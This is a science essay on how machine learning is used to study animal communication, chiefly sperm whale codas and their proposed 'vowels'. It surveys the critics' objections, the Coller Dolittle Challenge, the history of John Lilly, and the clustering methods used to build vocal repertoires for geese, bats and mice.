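The researchers trained the model on 2,209 codas of the five most common types. They then tested its generator by raising one bit at a time to values as high as 12.5, far outside the training range, while keeping the other four at zero. They measured 2,500 synthetic codas at each setting. Within the training range each bit affects several properties, but at extreme values one effect usually dominates, which makes it easier to see what the bit mainly controls.

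One bit controlled the number of clicks and how closely and evenly they were spaced. The method had therefore recovered features that biologists already used to classify codas. The network also produced codas with more clicks than any in its training data. The clicks in these codas were more evenly spaced, as they often are in long codas from real whales.

Above the training range, each one-unit increase in another bit raised the average frequency of the clicks by about 129 Hz, while none of the other four bits changed it by more than about 15 Hz. A separate bit controlled how much the frequency varied from click to click within a coda. Nobody had proposed that either property might be meaningful.

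Beguš and colleagues describe the procedure as causal inference. That is accurate for the network, because they changed an input and observed the output, but it provides much less evidence about whales. Training rewards any difference that recurs in the recordings and that another network can detect, whether it comes from the whale's deliberate control, the depth of the water, or the microphone. The researchers also had to choose which properties to measure, so the method could not reveal one they hadn't thought of. It worked well on human speech, where the same type of network learned to link words to particular bit patterns and people could check the answer. For codas, it suggested what to investigate, and researchers then did so using ordinary acoustics.

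### Coda vowels

Human vowels have a source and a filter. The vocal folds supply a stream of pulses, and the throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The strengthened bands, called formants, distinguish an "ah" from an "ee" even when both have the same pitch and length. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to whales. The phonic lips supply the pulses, which are the clicks, and the distal air sac next to them may act as the filter. The number of clicks then corresponds to a vowel's length, and their spacing to its pitch.

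To see the filter's effect, the researchers cut out the silences and joined the clicks of each coda end to end. They used codas made by the whale wearing the recording tag, which kept the distance to the microphone roughly constant. They analysed 1,214 of the 1,375 such codas. Some had a single formant below 10 kHz, averaging 5,780 Hz, and others had two, averaging 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. They named the first kind a-codas and the second i-codas, because the first two formants are close together in a human "ah" and far apart in an "ee".

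About 78% of all the codas consisted entirely of one kind of click. If clicks of the two kinds occurred at random, in roughly the proportions of a- and i-codas, only about 12% of five-click codas would be uniform. This uniformity doesn't show that whales control which kind of click they make, because anything that stays the same for a second or so, such as the whale's posture, would also give all the clicks in a coda the same sound.

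The alternation between codas is harder to explain that way. In two stretches of conversation, a whale called Pinchy switched back and forth between a- and i-codas while mostly repeating the 1+1+3 pattern. Under the old system of types, she seems to be repeating the same thing.

Some codas also changed frequency as they went along, which the paper compares to diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words like "cow". A whale named Fork made two codas with rising formants, then one with falling formants, then a level one. Simple physics suggests that a whale could do this. For a tube closed at both ends, the lowest resonant frequency is

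f = c / 2L,

where c is the speed of sound in air and L is the length of the tube. In one of these codas the frequency dropped from 7,827 to 6,397 Hz between two clicks, which would require the air sac to lengthen from about 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres. Nobody has watched a whale do it, and exact measurements of the sac are lacking.

A researcher labelled each coda a or i from its spectrogram, and the team then tuned the automatic analysis separately for each whale to match those labels as closely as possible. The agreement between the two, 79.5% to 100%, is therefore not an independent test of the labels. *how articulate are the whales*, a reassuring online reanalysis by an outsider who expected the result to fail, tried many settings for finding the spectral peaks. In more than half of them, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same.

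### What makes the two patterns?

That author nevertheless concluded that whales do not control the patterns, and specialists had already raised similar doubts. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell called the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". Rendell is a marine biologist at St Andrews who worked on the 2009 study of recording angles. He pointed out that each click contains several pulses, which can add ripples to a recording that were not in the original sound.

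The ripples arise when a sound overlaps with a slightly delayed copy of itself, because the two reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. The resulting peaks are spaced 1/τ apart, where τ is the delay. In the tag recordings, the second pulse came about 3.1 milliseconds after the first, which would put the peaks roughly 320 Hz apart. The two formants of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart, which would require a delay of only about 0.35 milliseconds. Beguš and colleagues' click-by-click test also used no sound from later than 1.5 milliseconds after the click's peak, before the second pulse normally arrives. The main train of pulses therefore seems a poor explanation for that test's results, but a reflection with a shorter delay, from somewhere in or on the whale, could still be responsible.

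The online critic proposes that sound leaves the head both directly and by way of the air sac, and that the two versions interfere. This would explain why the upper formant of an i-coda lies near the single formant of an a-coda. A resonance is also a pattern of sound interfering with its own reflections, so this account has much in common with the resonance account it is supposed to replace. The important question is whether the whale can change the path of the reflections.

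On that point, the critic argued that a click lasts about 5 milliseconds, too short for even the fastest known vertebrate muscles to reshape anything. Commenters on the post replied that a whale could set the shape of the sac before a coda and hold it. The critic then pointed to the 22% of codas with mixed clicks, where the sound can change within about a tenth of a second. That would be fast but within human ability, and the critic conceded that it was not completely implausible. Direct evidence is scarce. *Marine mammals as models for charting the evolution of social vocal rhythm* reports that toothed whales' sound-producing anatomy allows timing to within milliseconds, but that nobody has yet studied how their brains control it.

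Beguš told Science News that he had always worried about artefacts and that the team had been very careful. They found that the whales' heading and roll had practically no relation to the frequency of the spectral peaks. Depth did correlate with frequency (0.59), presumably because pressure squeezes the air sac as the whale descends. But depth can't explain all the variation, since one whale produced a falling coda followed by a rising one during the same dive. The best check on the effect of the microphone's position comes from two tagged whales, Sally and TBB. Sally's tag recorded TBB's codas with almost the same spectra as TBB's own tag did. However, only 17 codas were recorded by two tags, which is a small sample for such an important check.

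Recordings from more equipment and more whales would help test the a/i distinction. According to Beguš, by November 2025 the team had found the same pattern in codas that other laboratories had recorded with different equipment, but had not published the work. Other analyses in 2026 examined the sound of clicks but did not test the a/i distinction itself. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, grouped click waveforms automatically and found that they helped describe whole codas beyond timing alone. *Music of the Deep* (2026) found that standard measures of frequency did not reliably help predict the paper's own groups of codas in recordings from new sources.

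Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, has a different objection. She suspects that the pattern reflects arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the whale is, as similar patterns do in many animals. The pattern would then be a real feature of the sound and might carry information, but the whale wouldn't be producing it deliberately. Gero agrees that it might encode emotional state. The simplest version of King's idea doesn't easily explain Pinchy's rapid switching, unless the whale's arousal changed every few seconds.

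King also doubted that whales notice the pattern. The conversation between Pinchy and an untagged companion provides a small test of this. In 17 cases the two called within a second of each other and both vowels were clear. They used the same vowel in 10 of these, and chance would produce about 8 matches, given how often each whale used each vowel in those exchanges. These exchanges therefore show nothing like the matching of durations that Sharma and colleagues found. Beguš and colleagues leave open whether the exchange of vowels has any pattern. They argue only that whales can probably hear the difference between the vowels, because it lies within their range of good hearing and is visible in recordings of other whales nearby.

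Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for more than 40 years, thinks the pattern is "well worth exploring" but dislikes the word "vowel" because people may take it to mean that whales have something like human language. She remembers how unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s ended research on their communication. The paper calls the terms analogies and states that no link between coda vowels and meaning has been established. Public statements have been bolder. In National Geographic's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'*, Beguš described the coda system as "clean, razor-sharp, precise", which is hard to reconcile with mixed clicks in more than a fifth of the codas.

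### Do the vowels follow rules like those of speech?

In April 2026 the Proceedings of the Royal Society B published a second study, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026). Phonology is the study of how a language organises its sounds. If a- and i-codas were a by-product of recording, their use should not follow phonological rules. From a dataset of 3,948 codas from 15 whales, the study analysed only the little over 1,100 made by the whale wearing the tag. It reports five properties, each with a parallel in human speech.

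Two of them are weak evidence for anything language-like. First, whales differ in their usual pace. Atwood's a-codas last about 1.11 seconds and Pinchy's about 1.28. People also have habitual speaking rates, but individual differences in pace are hardly special to language. Second, a-codas are longer on average than i-codas, just as "ah" tends to be longer than "ee". In people this happens partly because the jaw has to move further for "ah". No similar cause is known in whales, and arousal could produce the same link if an excited whale clicked both faster and with a different sound.

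A coda's vowel is related to its rhythm. The 1+1+3 codas divide about evenly between a and i, while several other types, including 5R1 and 9i, are mostly a. Beguš and colleagues compare this to Slovenian, where some vowels tend to occur with a high tone and others with a low one. There is no obvious reason for a recording artefact to vary with rhythm, although it could if whales used certain coda types at certain depths.

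The i-codas also come in two lengths. Among 1+1+3 codas, the durations of i-codas had two peaks in at least three of the four whales with enough data, while the durations of a-codas had one peak in all four. The proposed parallel is with languages such as Latin that distinguish short and long vowels. Although four whales is a small sample, this is probably the hardest of the five findings to explain as a recording artefact, because the artefact would have to affect the timing of one vowel but not the other.

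The last property concerns mismatched clicks in mixed codas. The first click of a coda was more likely to mismatch the rest when the whale had just switched between a and i than when it had kept to the same vowel. Mismatched clicks at the edge of a coda often matched the neighbouring coda instead. Similarly, in speech, the "d" in "handbag" weakens because of the sound that follows. Maël Leroux, who studies primate communication at the University of Rennes, told Kemeny that this was one of the most striking findings. The pattern is consistent with a whale still adjusting its air sac when the new coda begins, but also with any other cause that changes gradually between codas, deliberate or not.

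These rules make a pure recording artefact less likely, which I think is their main addition to the 2025 paper, but they cannot show that the whales intend the difference. An earlier version of the study called the codas' durations "intentionally controlled" in its summary of *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*. Beguš told Kemeny they were "probably controlled", which is closer to the evidence.

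### What an alphabet would have to do

Sharma and colleagues call their chart of rhythms and tempos a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the International Phonetic Alphabet, which catalogues the sounds of human languages but doesn't show which differences distinguish words in a particular language. English speakers pronounce the "p" in "pin" with a puff of air that is missing from the "p" in "spin", and they rarely notice. In Hindi, the same difference can turn one word into another.

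Linguists identify which differences in sound can change meaning by looking for pairs of words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. In Hungarian, *bor* means wine, and *bór*, with a longer vowel, means boron. The equivalent for whales would be two codas that differ only in one feature, such as an ornament or a vowel, and to which whales respond differently. No coda feature has passed this test. Clan dialects do not pass it either, because they show that codas can mark which clan a whale belongs to, and an accent can mark where a person belongs without changing what their words mean.

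An alphabet also needs letters that mean nothing by themselves and recur in many words with unrelated meanings. Linguists call this duality of patterning, and Sharma and colleagues say their findings open up the possibility of a first example outside humans. They also describe an alternative, the honeybee's dance, in which each of several features directly indicates something, such as the direction of food or its distance. If rubato worked like that, a longer coda might mean more of something, and calling it a letter would be a mistake. The recordings fit both possibilities, as well as a system in which most of the variation means nothing to other whales.

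Mason Youngblood, who studies whale and songbird communication at Stony Brook University, called it "undeniable" in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* that the sounds can convey more information than people had thought. That seems right as a claim about capacity. The structural work now supplies precise candidates for testing whether whales use that capacity, such as two 1+1+3 codas of equal length, one a and one i. Gero's team has begun collecting data on where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda.

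## The case for starting from behaviour

Many field biologists would have collected Gero's behavioural data first. They think understanding a signal means finding out who gives it, when, and what the others do next. Luke Rendell, the St Andrews biologist who dismissed the comparison with vowels, argues in Hulick's *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?* (2025) that until researchers work out the meaning, "it doesn't matter whether it looks like language or not."

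Some of them go further and say that "decoding a language" is the wrong aim. A codebreaker assumes that an ordinary message lies behind the cipher, and Rendell doubts that codas have one. The whales' overlapping, matched codas remind him of a chorus or a duet. The whales depend on each other to fend off orcas and raise their young, and he suggests that codas help hold their groups together, as music and dancing do for people. If he is right, someone could transcribe every coda accurately and still misunderstand why the whales make them.

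### What a recording leaves out

A program that groups calls by sound may group them differently from the animals. Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026) describes how Yossi Yovel, Mor Taub and colleagues illustrated this problem with toddlers who could not yet talk, because adults can tell at least roughly what a toddler wants. The recordings came from toddlers in distress, calling for a parent or asking for food. The researchers grouped them using a standard acoustic method and two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. The networks did better than the standard method, but they still separated some calls with similar messages and grouped some with different ones. They also missed the rising urgency in a series of calls.

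The sample was small, and the result doesn't show that machine learning must fail. It also doesn't refute Goldwasser and colleagues, whose translator relies on how messages fit together, not on similar sounds having similar meanings. But a program that prepared their transcript by sound alone could make the same mistakes the networks made with the toddlers.

A microphone also misses any part of a message that isn't sound. Oded Rechavi, Yovel's co-author on the 2023 essay about Doctor Dolittle, studies nematodes, tiny worms that communicate by secreting chemicals. Honeybees may pay attention to each other's electric fields. If an animal uses smells or electromagnetic signals that people cannot sense, Yovel told Nautilus, "we're completely blind to the communication." Instruments can detect some of these signals, but only if researchers think to use the right ones.

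Categories chosen by people can also limit what a model finds. *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (Advanced Science News, 2023) reports that Yovel's team trained a model to tell from fruit bats' calls whether the bats were fighting over food, sex or a sleeping position. People chose those categories, and a classifier trained on human labels can't discover situations that people have no name for, in which bats may also call.

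There may also be very little to translate. Yovel and Rechavi expect most animal communication to concern a limited set of situations, such as mating, foraging and threats. In Ynetnews' *'Talking to animals as people fantasize*, Yovel imagines telling a dolphin "Yossi, come. There's food", using a whistle that identifies Yossi and, if dolphins have them, whistles for "come" and "food". He doesn't expect anyone to discuss the Gulf of Mexico with a dolphin. If he is right, decoding most species means working out what a dozen or so calls do. Biologists can do that with notebooks and loudspeakers, so software would mainly save them time.

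Rendell made a bolder argument in The Conversation in 2024. He wrote that two people with no common language soon start exchanging ideas, whereas biologists have studied whales and dolphins closely for decades without finding a language. "If language was there, I think we would have found it by now," he concluded. The comparison is weaker than it looks because two strangers have the same senses and much the same concerns, and people share neither with a sperm whale. Biologists had also listened to codas for decades before Sharma and colleagues noticed that whales match the durations of each other's codas.

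His narrower point is harder to answer. He sees no evidence that sperm whales arrange codas of different tempos in anything like the complex sequences of human language. He says there is better evidence for complex sequencing rules in Bengalese finches, yet nobody writes headlines claiming that the finches have a phonetic alphabet.

The last argument is that long fieldwork supplies facts that no recording contains. In the summer of 2023, Project CETI researchers were watching a family of sperm whales off Dominica when a female called Rounder, whom Gero had known since she was a calf, gave birth. According to Hulick, the whales went unusually quiet just before the birth, and when they started clicking again the equipment picked up codas that the team had not heard before. The team had not published this by July 2025. A program with only the audio would have had a silence followed by some unfamiliar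 codas, but the people on the boat also knew that there was a newborn, who its mother was and which whales were with her.

### What would count as talking to an animal

Yovel and Rechavi's essay grew out of a conference on AI at Tel Aviv University, where Yovel spoke about the limits of chatbots for this kind of work. Rechavi texted him to ask whether giving a worm a chemical signal and getting a reaction counted as talking to it. Yovel thought it was borderline, because the exchange worked in only one situation. They decided to write down what would count as talking to an animal, using the Turing test as their model. A machine passes that test if a person conversing with it cannot tell that it is a machine.

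ScienceAlert lists their three criteria. The program must use the animal's own signals rather than teach it new ones. It must use them in a variety of situations, so a single alarm or courtship call is not enough. And the animal must respond measurably, "as if it were communicating with a conspecific" (a member of its own species).

Trained animals fail the first criterion. Mr Waffles, a Yorkshire terrier on TikTok, presses buttons that play recorded English words, such as "hungry". Pilcher points out that this is at best a dog using human language. It may show something about what dogs can learn, but not what a bark means to another dog. A dog that obeys spoken commands fails for the same reason.

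The honeybee robot comes much closer to meeting the criteria. Foragers use the waggle dance to direct other bees to food, and researchers built a robot that performs the dance for a destination they choose. Live bees followed the robot's dance and flew there. The robot uses the bees' own signal and gets the right response, but it fails the second criterion because the dance works in only one context, telling bees where to go.

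The robot also works without reproducing everything in the dance. Yovel and Rechavi suspect that a real dance includes touch and sound cues about the quality of the food, and Yovel thinks the robot might have recruited more bees if it had imitated their electric fields. So getting the expected response doesn't prove that researchers have understood the whole signal.

Playing one recorded call usually fails the second criterion as well. When scientists played a call to a humpback whale, it answered with similar calls and then lost interest. They described this as "conversing", and Rendell objected. He wrote that, by that standard, biologists have been having better conversations with birds for decades, in more than 600 playback studies.

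It is also hard to tell what a computer-generated call means to an animal. Yovel's laboratory used a model to produce a bat sound that no bat had ever made, and nobody knows whether it means "hello", "go away" or nothing. If a bat moved an ear on hearing it, the researchers could not tell whether it had recognised a greeting or merely noticed a noise. Yovel says that recording the bat's brain activity would not tell them either.

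The criteria test whether people can take part in an animal's communication, which isn't the same as understanding it. A biologist might learn exactly what a chemical signal does but have no way to produce it. A program could also pass for a while without understanding much, like the faulty translator in Goldwasser and colleagues' story, which lets two beings chat happily. Requiring several contexts helps, because a program that has the meanings wrong is less likely to get suitable responses in all of them.

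### The Coller Dolittle Challenge

The essay caught the attention of Jeremy Coller, a British entrepreneur. In May 2024 his foundation and Tel Aviv University announced the Coller Dolittle Challenge, with Yovel as chair of the judges. The grand prize is either a $10 million equity investment or $500,000 in cash (Jeremy Coller Foundation, *$10 million prize for Interspecies Two-Way Communication using generative AI models announced*, 2024). To win it, a team must get an animal to communicate independently without recognising that it is dealing with humans.

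There is also an annual prize of $100,000 for work already done. The Coller-Dolittle Prize rules require entrants to use non-invasive methods and make their data public. Entrants must also demonstrate communication in more than one context with the animal's own signals, and a measurable response to signals broadcast to it. These rules are looser than the essay's criteria because they accept any measurable response and let a team enter by deciphering a communication system without taking part in it.

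Laela Sayigh's team won the 2025 prize for finding whistles that many dolphins share and that might work like words, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Researchers awarded for identifying first evidence of possible language-like communication in dolphins* (2025). Julie Elie won the 2026 prize for finding that zebra finches classify their calls more by meaning than by sound, according to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026).

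Yovel admitted to *The Brussels Times* that the 2025 finalists did not really meet all the criteria. Both winners had used years of observation, and Sayigh said her team's library of whistles would not exist without more than five decades of research on the Sarasota dolphins.

Even the prize's organisers disagree about how far this work will get. Coller said in 2026 that he had "absolute conviction we'll crack the code by 2030". Yovel had earlier told Ynetnews that talking to animals as people fantasise about it "won't happen". By 2026 he too was describing rapid progress towards two-way communication, though he may have meant something as modest as "Yossi, come."

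### John Lilly and the fear of another false promise

Sceptics have in mind the history of John Lilly. Steingo's *Interspecies Communication* (2023) describes him as an American neuroscientist who won major research grants in the 1950s and 1960s and had a reputation as a brilliant eccentric. In May 1958 he made dramatic claims to the American Psychiatric Association about the intelligence and linguistic abilities of bottlenose dolphins. The Wilson Quarterly's *Off the Dolphin Deep End*, which draws on the historian D. Graham Burnett, calls his evidence "small and entirely anecdotal", but newspapers on both coasts ran the story. Lilly soon received federal grants, which he used to build a dolphin laboratory on St Thomas in the US Virgin Islands.

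Lilly's claims about dolphin language grew faster than the evidence for them. The profile *John Lilly* reports that only some observers could make out words in the dolphins' sounds, and even they disagreed about the interpretation. Lilly was also impressed by the size and complexity of the dolphin brain. He began to say publicly that dolphins had a language as rich as ours, and that people could discuss philosophy with them if the two species learned a common language. At a 1961 meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence at Green Bank, he argued that dolphins were another advanced intelligence on Earth, according to daviddarling.info's *Lilly, John Cunningam (1915–2001)*.

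Rendell says that Lilly's claims kept the discovery of signature whistles obscure for far too long and gave the whole field a bad reputation for decades. Herzing remembers the period similarly. No one knows how much research would otherwise have happened, but signature whistles were a real finding about how dolphins use sound, and they got less attention than the idea that dolphins were philosophers.

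Rendell fears a repeat of the Lilly episode. Project CETI's name is a play on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and its leaders have argued that understanding whales would help people if they ever met aliens. These promises resemble Lilly's, but critics can check far more of the project's evidence than they could of his anecdotes. Sharma and colleagues measured thousands of codas, and outsiders have been able to argue in detail about whether coda vowels are an artefact.

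The criticism has continued. In 2025 Rendell called the idea that people could learn to talk with whales "an unfortunate and unjustified promise". In September 2026 he complained that some organisations speak of decoding animal communication as a matter of "when", not "if" (*Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?*, bdnews24.com, 2026, relaying interviews from the Guardian). In the same article, Stephanie King, the Bristol dolphin researcher, said "we're doing the animals a disservice" by asking whether people will ever speak dolphin. She would rather study the dolphins' system on its own terms. Joyce Poole, an expert on African savanna elephants, called the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and said that understanding how elephants communicate is enough.

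King still thinks AI can transform research if people use it responsibly, but she makes her students match photographs of dolphin fins by hand, because learning the details of behaviour takes time. Rendell rejects the argument that conservationists need a translator to find out what whales want. He is sure they would ask people to stop killing them, stop polluting their water and be quiet for a while.

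### The reply from Project CETI and Earth Species Project

Project CETI already collects data on behaviour alongside sound, so it would be unfair to describe its work as "translation from recordings alone". Its tags log heart rate, depth, temperature and body position, and the team can use time stamps to match all this to the drone video. Gero, a field biologist, became the project's biology lead in 2020.

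Staff at both organisations also argue that machines can find things worth testing that people would miss. Katherine Zacarian of Earth Species Project told Nautilus that the technology lets people "see patterns that we may not perceive". The neural network that pointed to the frequency of coda clicks is probably the best example so far. Scientific American suggests that machine learning could also help to sort through the actions recorded in an ethogram, a biologist's catalogue of what a species does, and find new patterns in them.

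This is a good answer to the charge that the projects ignore behaviour. It also suggests that Rendell's remark about meaning was too sweeping, because good experiments depend on knowing how codas vary, as Sharma and colleagues pointed out. It is a weaker defence of the publicity. Daniela Rus of Project CETI told Hulick that the coda "alphabet" was an important step towards understanding codas as "a true language-like system", but said in the same article that she still didn't understand what the whales were saying.

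Although Yovel and Rechavi are known as sceptics, they agree with part of the reply. They recommend using unsupervised programs to find contexts in the data, because human labels carry human bias. But such programs also find spurious correlations, so Yovel and Rechavi want controlled experiments to check each result. For instance, if a program identifies a call as an alarm, the animals should flee when they hear it.

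## Are the units a machine finds the units the animals use?

All three approaches need a list of units. Goldwasser and colleagues' translator works on a transcript, Sharma and colleagues had to decide which codas share a rhythm, and a field biologist who notes what follows each call has to decide which calls count as the same. Unsupervised programs can produce this list from more recordings than anyone could sort by ear. But the list depends on choices researchers make, and the animals may divide the same sounds differently.

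### From a recording to a repertoire

A program first has to detect the calls. For *Ultrasonic signals support a large-scale communication landscape in wild mice*, Perrier, Lego and colleagues (2025) left 23 recorders for 12 days among the bushes where African striped mice live. Two neural networks flagged 247,089 sounds as calls. People checked all the recordings and kept 122,619. The rest, just over half, were mainly electronic noise and the calls of other species such as whistling rats. In a test sample, almost everything they kept was a real call, but the procedure had missed about 16% of the mice's calls.

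The program then cuts the sound into segments, usually at silences. Suppose a bird makes two sounds, *ka* and *wee*, and a recording contains three bursts: *ka ka wee*, *ka wee* and *ka ka*. Within a burst, the silence lasts 30 milliseconds between two *ka*s and 80 milliseconds before a *wee*. The repertoire the program finds depends on how long a silence must be to end a unit.

| Shortest silence that ends a unit | Units in the recording | Repertoire |
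|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 7 | *ka*, *wee* |
| 50 milliseconds | 5 | *ka*, *kaka*, *wee* |
| 100 milliseconds | 3 | *kaka*, *kawee*, *kakawee* |

A recording can be divided into units in several ways that all describe it correctly, and only the animals' behaviour could show which units matter to them. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz, 2025) gives the example of pied babblers, which combine two calls, A and B, into AB and BAB. The two combinations have different meanings, but B has none by itself. A program that cut at every silence would list B as a separate unit. Some members of the crow family hardly pause, so silences are little help. For budgerigars, one team's program instead cuts at abrupt changes in properties such as pitch and loudness.

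Each segment then becomes a set of numbers. *Investigating the structure of the greylag goose vocal repertoire* (Gies, Lesigang and colleagues, 2026) tried four ways of doing this with 6,651 syllables from a flock in Austria. The simplest was a list of 23 measurements the researchers chose, such as duration. The second was the whole spectrogram, a grid of 25 by 201 brightness values, and the third was a rough outline of the sound's spectrum. The fourth used a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each spectrogram into 128 numbers, called an embedding, and rebuild the spectrogram from them. The training also discourages scattered embeddings, so nearby embeddings tend to produce similar sounds.

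Researchers often compress these numbers again with a method called UMAP. It links each call to its most similar neighbours, then arranges the calls in a few dimensions so that linked calls stay close together. In two dimensions, this gives maps with clusters of dots that look like call types, but the gaps between clusters are hard to interpret, and a different setting or random start can change the map. *Embryonic exposure to valproic acid influences chick vocalizations* (2026) therefore uses its UMAP map only as an illustration and bases its statistical tests on the original acoustic measurements.

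Finally, an algorithm groups the calls into clusters. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance and assigns each call to the nearest cluster centre. HDBSCAN finds regions where calls are densely packed. It determines the number of clusters itself, but researchers still decide how many calls a dense region must contain to count as a cluster. Leiden, which Gies and colleagues also tried, finds groups of calls with many links to one another.

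Choosing the number of clusters is hard because adding more keeps improving the fit, so fit alone can't settle the number. Suppose six *wee* notes last 100, 110, 120, 200, 210 and 260 milliseconds. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the notes and their cluster centres. The lowest possible total is about 21,500 with one cluster, 2,270 with two, 250 with three, and zero with six, when every note is its own type.

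One common alternative is the silhouette score, which for each note is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the note's average distance from the others in its cluster and b is its average distance from the notes in the nearest other cluster. Averaged over the six notes, two clusters score 0.76 and three score 0.70 (a note alone in its cluster counts as zero). On this measure the bird has a short *wee* and a long one. The note of 260 milliseconds could still be a rare third type, and six notes are too few to tell.

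With the geese, such choices greatly changed the number of clusters. People who knew the flock had sorted the syllables into six types, but Gies and colleagues got anywhere from 2 to 33 clusters across their many runs, with a median of 3. HDBSCAN found an average of 14 clusters from the outlines of the spectrum and 3 from the full spectrograms. Silhouette scores did not help in choosing among the four representations. Their averages all lay between 0.65 and 0.72, and the highest belonged to the autoencoder, which tended to lump together calls that people keep apart.

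The higher counts mostly came from splitting the same few broad groups more finely, so the methods disagreed less than it appears from the range. One combination, HDBSCAN with the 23 measurements and the whole collection of calls, came close to the human sorting, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers could tell it was the best only because they already had the human labels, which took the geese's behaviour into account. Anyone starting on an unfamiliar species would have no such labels to compare with.

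*Associative Syntax and Maximal Repetitions reveal context-dependent complexity in fruit bat communication* (2025) deals with this problem by using another clustering method as a stand-in for the truth. That method gave about 27 syllable types per bat, which agrees with earlier estimates but depends on a threshold the researchers set for how different two syllables must be to count as separate types.

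### Separate types or a continuum

K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the calls vary continuously. In 2020 Tim Sainburg and colleagues mapped the sounds of many species with UMAP. Songbirds' notes tended to form separate clusters, while many mammals' calls formed a continuous spread. According to Gies and colleagues, the study also found that UMAP followed by HDBSCAN came closest to how people sorted two songbirds' notes.

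A year later Jack Goffinet and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on the song of zebra finches and the ultrasonic calls of laboratory mice. The learned features did better than hand-picked ones on several common tasks. The finches' syllables formed clear clusters, while the mouse calls, which researchers had sorted into types for years, formed a continuum. Biologists call a repertoire like the finches' discrete and one like the mice's graded.

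Many repertoires contain both distinct call types and ones that overlap. When Gies and colleagues trained a classifier on 23 measurements of each goose call, it mistook 28% of contact calls for recruitment calls, which geese give before take-off, and half of the alarm calls for departure calls. Distance calls, which geese use to find each other when they are out of sight, were clearly distinct. Gies and colleagues suggest this is because geese that cannot see the caller have fewer clues to what is going on, so they need a call that is hard to mistake.

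A listener can perceive graded sounds as discrete signals. Neuroscience News' *Birds Categorize Colors Just Like Humans Do* describes an experiment in which zebra finches divided a continuous range of hues from orange to red into two categories. They might do the same with sounds that shade into each other on a map. Conversely, many call types can have similar functions. Salis and colleagues cite a count of 79 kinds of "caw" in northern ravens as an example.

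Some researchers avoid the problem by not sorting calls into types. *chatter* (Youngblood, 2025) describes a software library that represents a song or call sequence as a path through an autoencoder's embeddings. To measure complexity, the library adds up the distances between successive sounds and divides by the duration. A hypothetical song with four jumps of 0.5 in two seconds would score 1 per second, and a song that repeats one note exactly would score 0. The library also estimates how predictable the next sound is, how rare each sound is, and how similar two sequences are. It computes all these measures from the full embeddings and uses two-dimensional maps only for display.

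This suits graded repertoires, because it doesn't force intermediate calls into one type or another. But the usual procedure cuts the recording into units first, so *ka ka wee* could be a path with two jumps or a single point, depending on the cuts. The distances also come from the model, so a jump that is large in the embeddings may be barely noticeable to birds.

### Click types in sperm whale codas

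Sperm whale codas are easy to divide into clicks, but it is much less clear how many kinds of click there are. Sinha and Chavan went beyond timing and grouped clicks by waveform. They used 1,952 codas from 63 recordings, and for the main analysis of clicks kept 1,132 codas with no shared or overlapping audio. They fed the clicks to eight families of audio models that other groups had trained, and clustered each set of embeddings with k-means. They then assigned two clicks to the same type if the separate clusterings tended to group them together. This produced 12 types of click, and the same procedure, applied separately to whole codas, produced 32 types of coda.

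At first, the types changed when the same recordings were stored in a different order, even though storage order has nothing to do with the whales. Sinha and Chavan fixed this by always sorting the files the same way before clustering, which gave identical groups every time. The fix left the separate k-means groupings unchanged, which suggests that the instability arose when the program combined them. Sinha and Chavan acknowledge that the resulting categories are still not the only possible ones. Another fixed order might have given slightly different types just as reliably.

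A model given only the timing of a coda's clicks chose the right one of the 32 coda types 14% of the time in recordings it had not trained on. Adding the click types raised this to 26%, so the sound of the clicks seems to carry information that their timing does not. However, the recordings came from only four independent pools, too few for the exact test used to reach the usual 5% threshold, however consistent the gain. The result may not hold for other recordings.

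The click types correspond to physical differences in the sound. Sinha and Chavan correctly predicted a click's type 13.8% of the time from direct measurements of its frequencies and loudness over time, compared with 10.0% when they shuffled the labels among clicks from the same recording. The difference is small but real. In a separate test, loudness and background noise alone gave 13.1%, so the types partly reflect recording conditions.

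The results on order were weaker. One click's type helped to predict the next in the set of clicks that people had marked, but not in the somewhat different set that an independent program detected. Including the order of clicks also made predictions of the coda type slightly worse.

Sequences of whole codas at first seemed to give a stronger result. Knowing the previous coda reduced uncertainty about the next one by 2.6 bits, and knowing the one before that reduced it by a further 0.18 bits. But a stricter comparison, which preserved how neighbouring codas followed each other within each stretch of recording, explained the extra 0.18 bits equally well. The whales may therefore have no rule that reaches back two codas.

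Sinha and Chavan say they have not shown that whales perceive these categories. Their recordings also lack reliable labels for the caller, the social group and the published coda type, so the November 2026 version of the paper drops earlier comparisons that relied on those labels. The click types describe the recordings, but nobody knows yet whether they match anything whales listen for.

### A distinction that striped mice respond to

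Perrier and colleagues sorted their 122,619 striped mouse calls into five types from earlier work on captive mice, rather than trying to discover new ones. The types have names like "flat", "up" and "down" for the way the pitch moves. On a hand-labelled sample of 2,123 calls, the program's label matched the person's 89% of the time.

The mice used these types differently in different places. Around their nests, half of the calls were flat, 38% were up calls and only 3% were down calls. In bushes on the border between two groups' territories, the share of down calls was about 32 percentage points higher. Down calls therefore carry some information about location, and perhaps about conflict with neighbours. But the border recorders picked up only 1,211 calls, and nobody knows which mice made them, so a few individuals could have made many of the down calls.

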